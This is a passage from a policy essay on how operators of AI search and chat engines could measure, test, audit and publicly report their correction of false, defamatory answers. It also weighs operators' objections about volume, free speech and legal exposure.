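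The published figures also have to include unfinished cases. Suppose an operator receives 100 valid notices and corrects 95 answers in one day each and the other five in 200 days each. The median is one day, while the average is 10.95 days. If the operator leaves out the five slow cases because they are still open at the end of the quarter, the average also falls to one day. A better summary would give the median and the share still uncorrected after 30 days, which is 5% in this example.

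Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* recommends that platforms publish how many Take It Down requests they receive, what share they accept, and what share they reject as invalid. An operator could publish the same figures for requests to correct false answers. It could also report the share of refusals reversed on appeal, the number of claims it has only suppressed, and how often false claims have recurred 30 days after a fix. Separate figures for mergers, inventions and false source pages would show which problems it is slow to repair.

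An outside tester should choose the cases and write new questions, because an operator could otherwise tune its filter to a known test. If the tester picks 60 closed cases at random and the false claim has returned in none of them, the share of failed corrections could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. At 300 answers per case, the test needs 18,000 answers, a small number for a company that handles millions of questions.

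Such testing could build on existing audits. In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google responds to outside auditors' recommendations on how it handles notices under EU law. The same law may soon cover more of ChatGPT. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), the European Commission has been assessing whether to designate ChatGPT's search feature as a very large search engine, after OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. But an auditor can approve a complaints form without asking the engine about Quellmere, so the audit would also have to test the engine's answers.

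Researchers could also examine the notices. Google sends copies of certain legal removal requests to Lumen, a research archive at Harvard. A similar archive of notices about false answers would have to remove names and keep its pages out of search indexes. Otherwise an engine could retrieve Quellmere's complaint and repeat the accusation in it.

None of this reaches customers who have already read a false answer. In the Quellmere example, 1,260 false answers appeared before the notice. An operator could post a message in the affected chats, such as "Our answer of 10 March confused Quellmere Windows with another company". This wording corrects the error without mentioning fraud to someone who only skimmed the answer.

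To notify users of a correction, the operator has to know which accounts received the false answer, and that conflicts with short retention periods. It couldn't notify someone whose temporary chat it has since deleted, and it may be unable to contact someone who searched without signing in. A reasonable commitment would cover only serious false accusations and users the operator can still identify from its ordinary records. Keeping everyone's chats for years in case one contains an error would cause more harm through lost privacy than the notices would prevent.

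### Operators' objections

Google can correct individual answers as well as make broad updates. When people shared strange AI Overviews in 2024, it responded that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one" and that it preferred updates that help broad sets of queries, as Search Engine Land reported. It has since removed Overviews for particular liver-test searches. Broad updates prevent errors that nobody has noticed, but Quellmere's owner can't tell from them whether one accusation has gone.

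A Google spokesperson described Overviews as "dynamic and frequently changing" when discussing the false answer about Ashley MacIsaac, according to Search Engine Journal. That is a fair reason not to promise that a false claim will never return, but an operator can still promise a low recurrence rate, tested on a stated date.

Anthropic warns that a correction may not always be possible, which is reasonable if correction means changing a model's weights. OpenAI told a complainant that it couldn't block a false date of birth without also blocking other information about the person. Operators should therefore commit to correcting the answers users receive, by whatever method they choose. If even a filter for one claim would hide too much accurate information, the operator could explain this in its record and let an appeal body decide.

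The volume of notices is a stronger objection. If an operator received defamation notices about its answers at the rate Google receives them about Maps in the EU, it would get about 5,100 a day. At 20 minutes each, these would occupy about 245 reviewers for seven hours every day. If software could safely settle the same share of notices as it does on Maps, about 84 reviewers would be enough. Generating 300 answers for each notice would cost about $4,800 a day at the GPT-6.2 Sol prices given earlier, excluding marking and web searches. A large operator could afford this, but a small one might have to limit the 48-hour deadline to accusations of crime, fraud or professional misconduct.

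Free-speech groups may object to any fast removal rule. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, argues that the Take It Down Act threatens free expression and due process and covers a much broader range of content than it should. The same risk applies to answers, so the deadline should require a decision within 48 hours, not automatic removal. An operator could meet the deadline by refusing the request and giving reasons.

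Operators' lawyers may worry most about the dated record. If an employee writes on 24 March that an accusation is false and the engine repeats the accusation in May, a US plaintiff has evidence that the company knew it was false. An operator might therefore prefer to give a vague reply. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by barring plaintiffs from using a quick correction as proof of fault, much as US federal courts generally exclude repairs made after an accident as evidence of negligence. That protection shouldn't cover an operator that confirmed an accusation was false and then left it in place.
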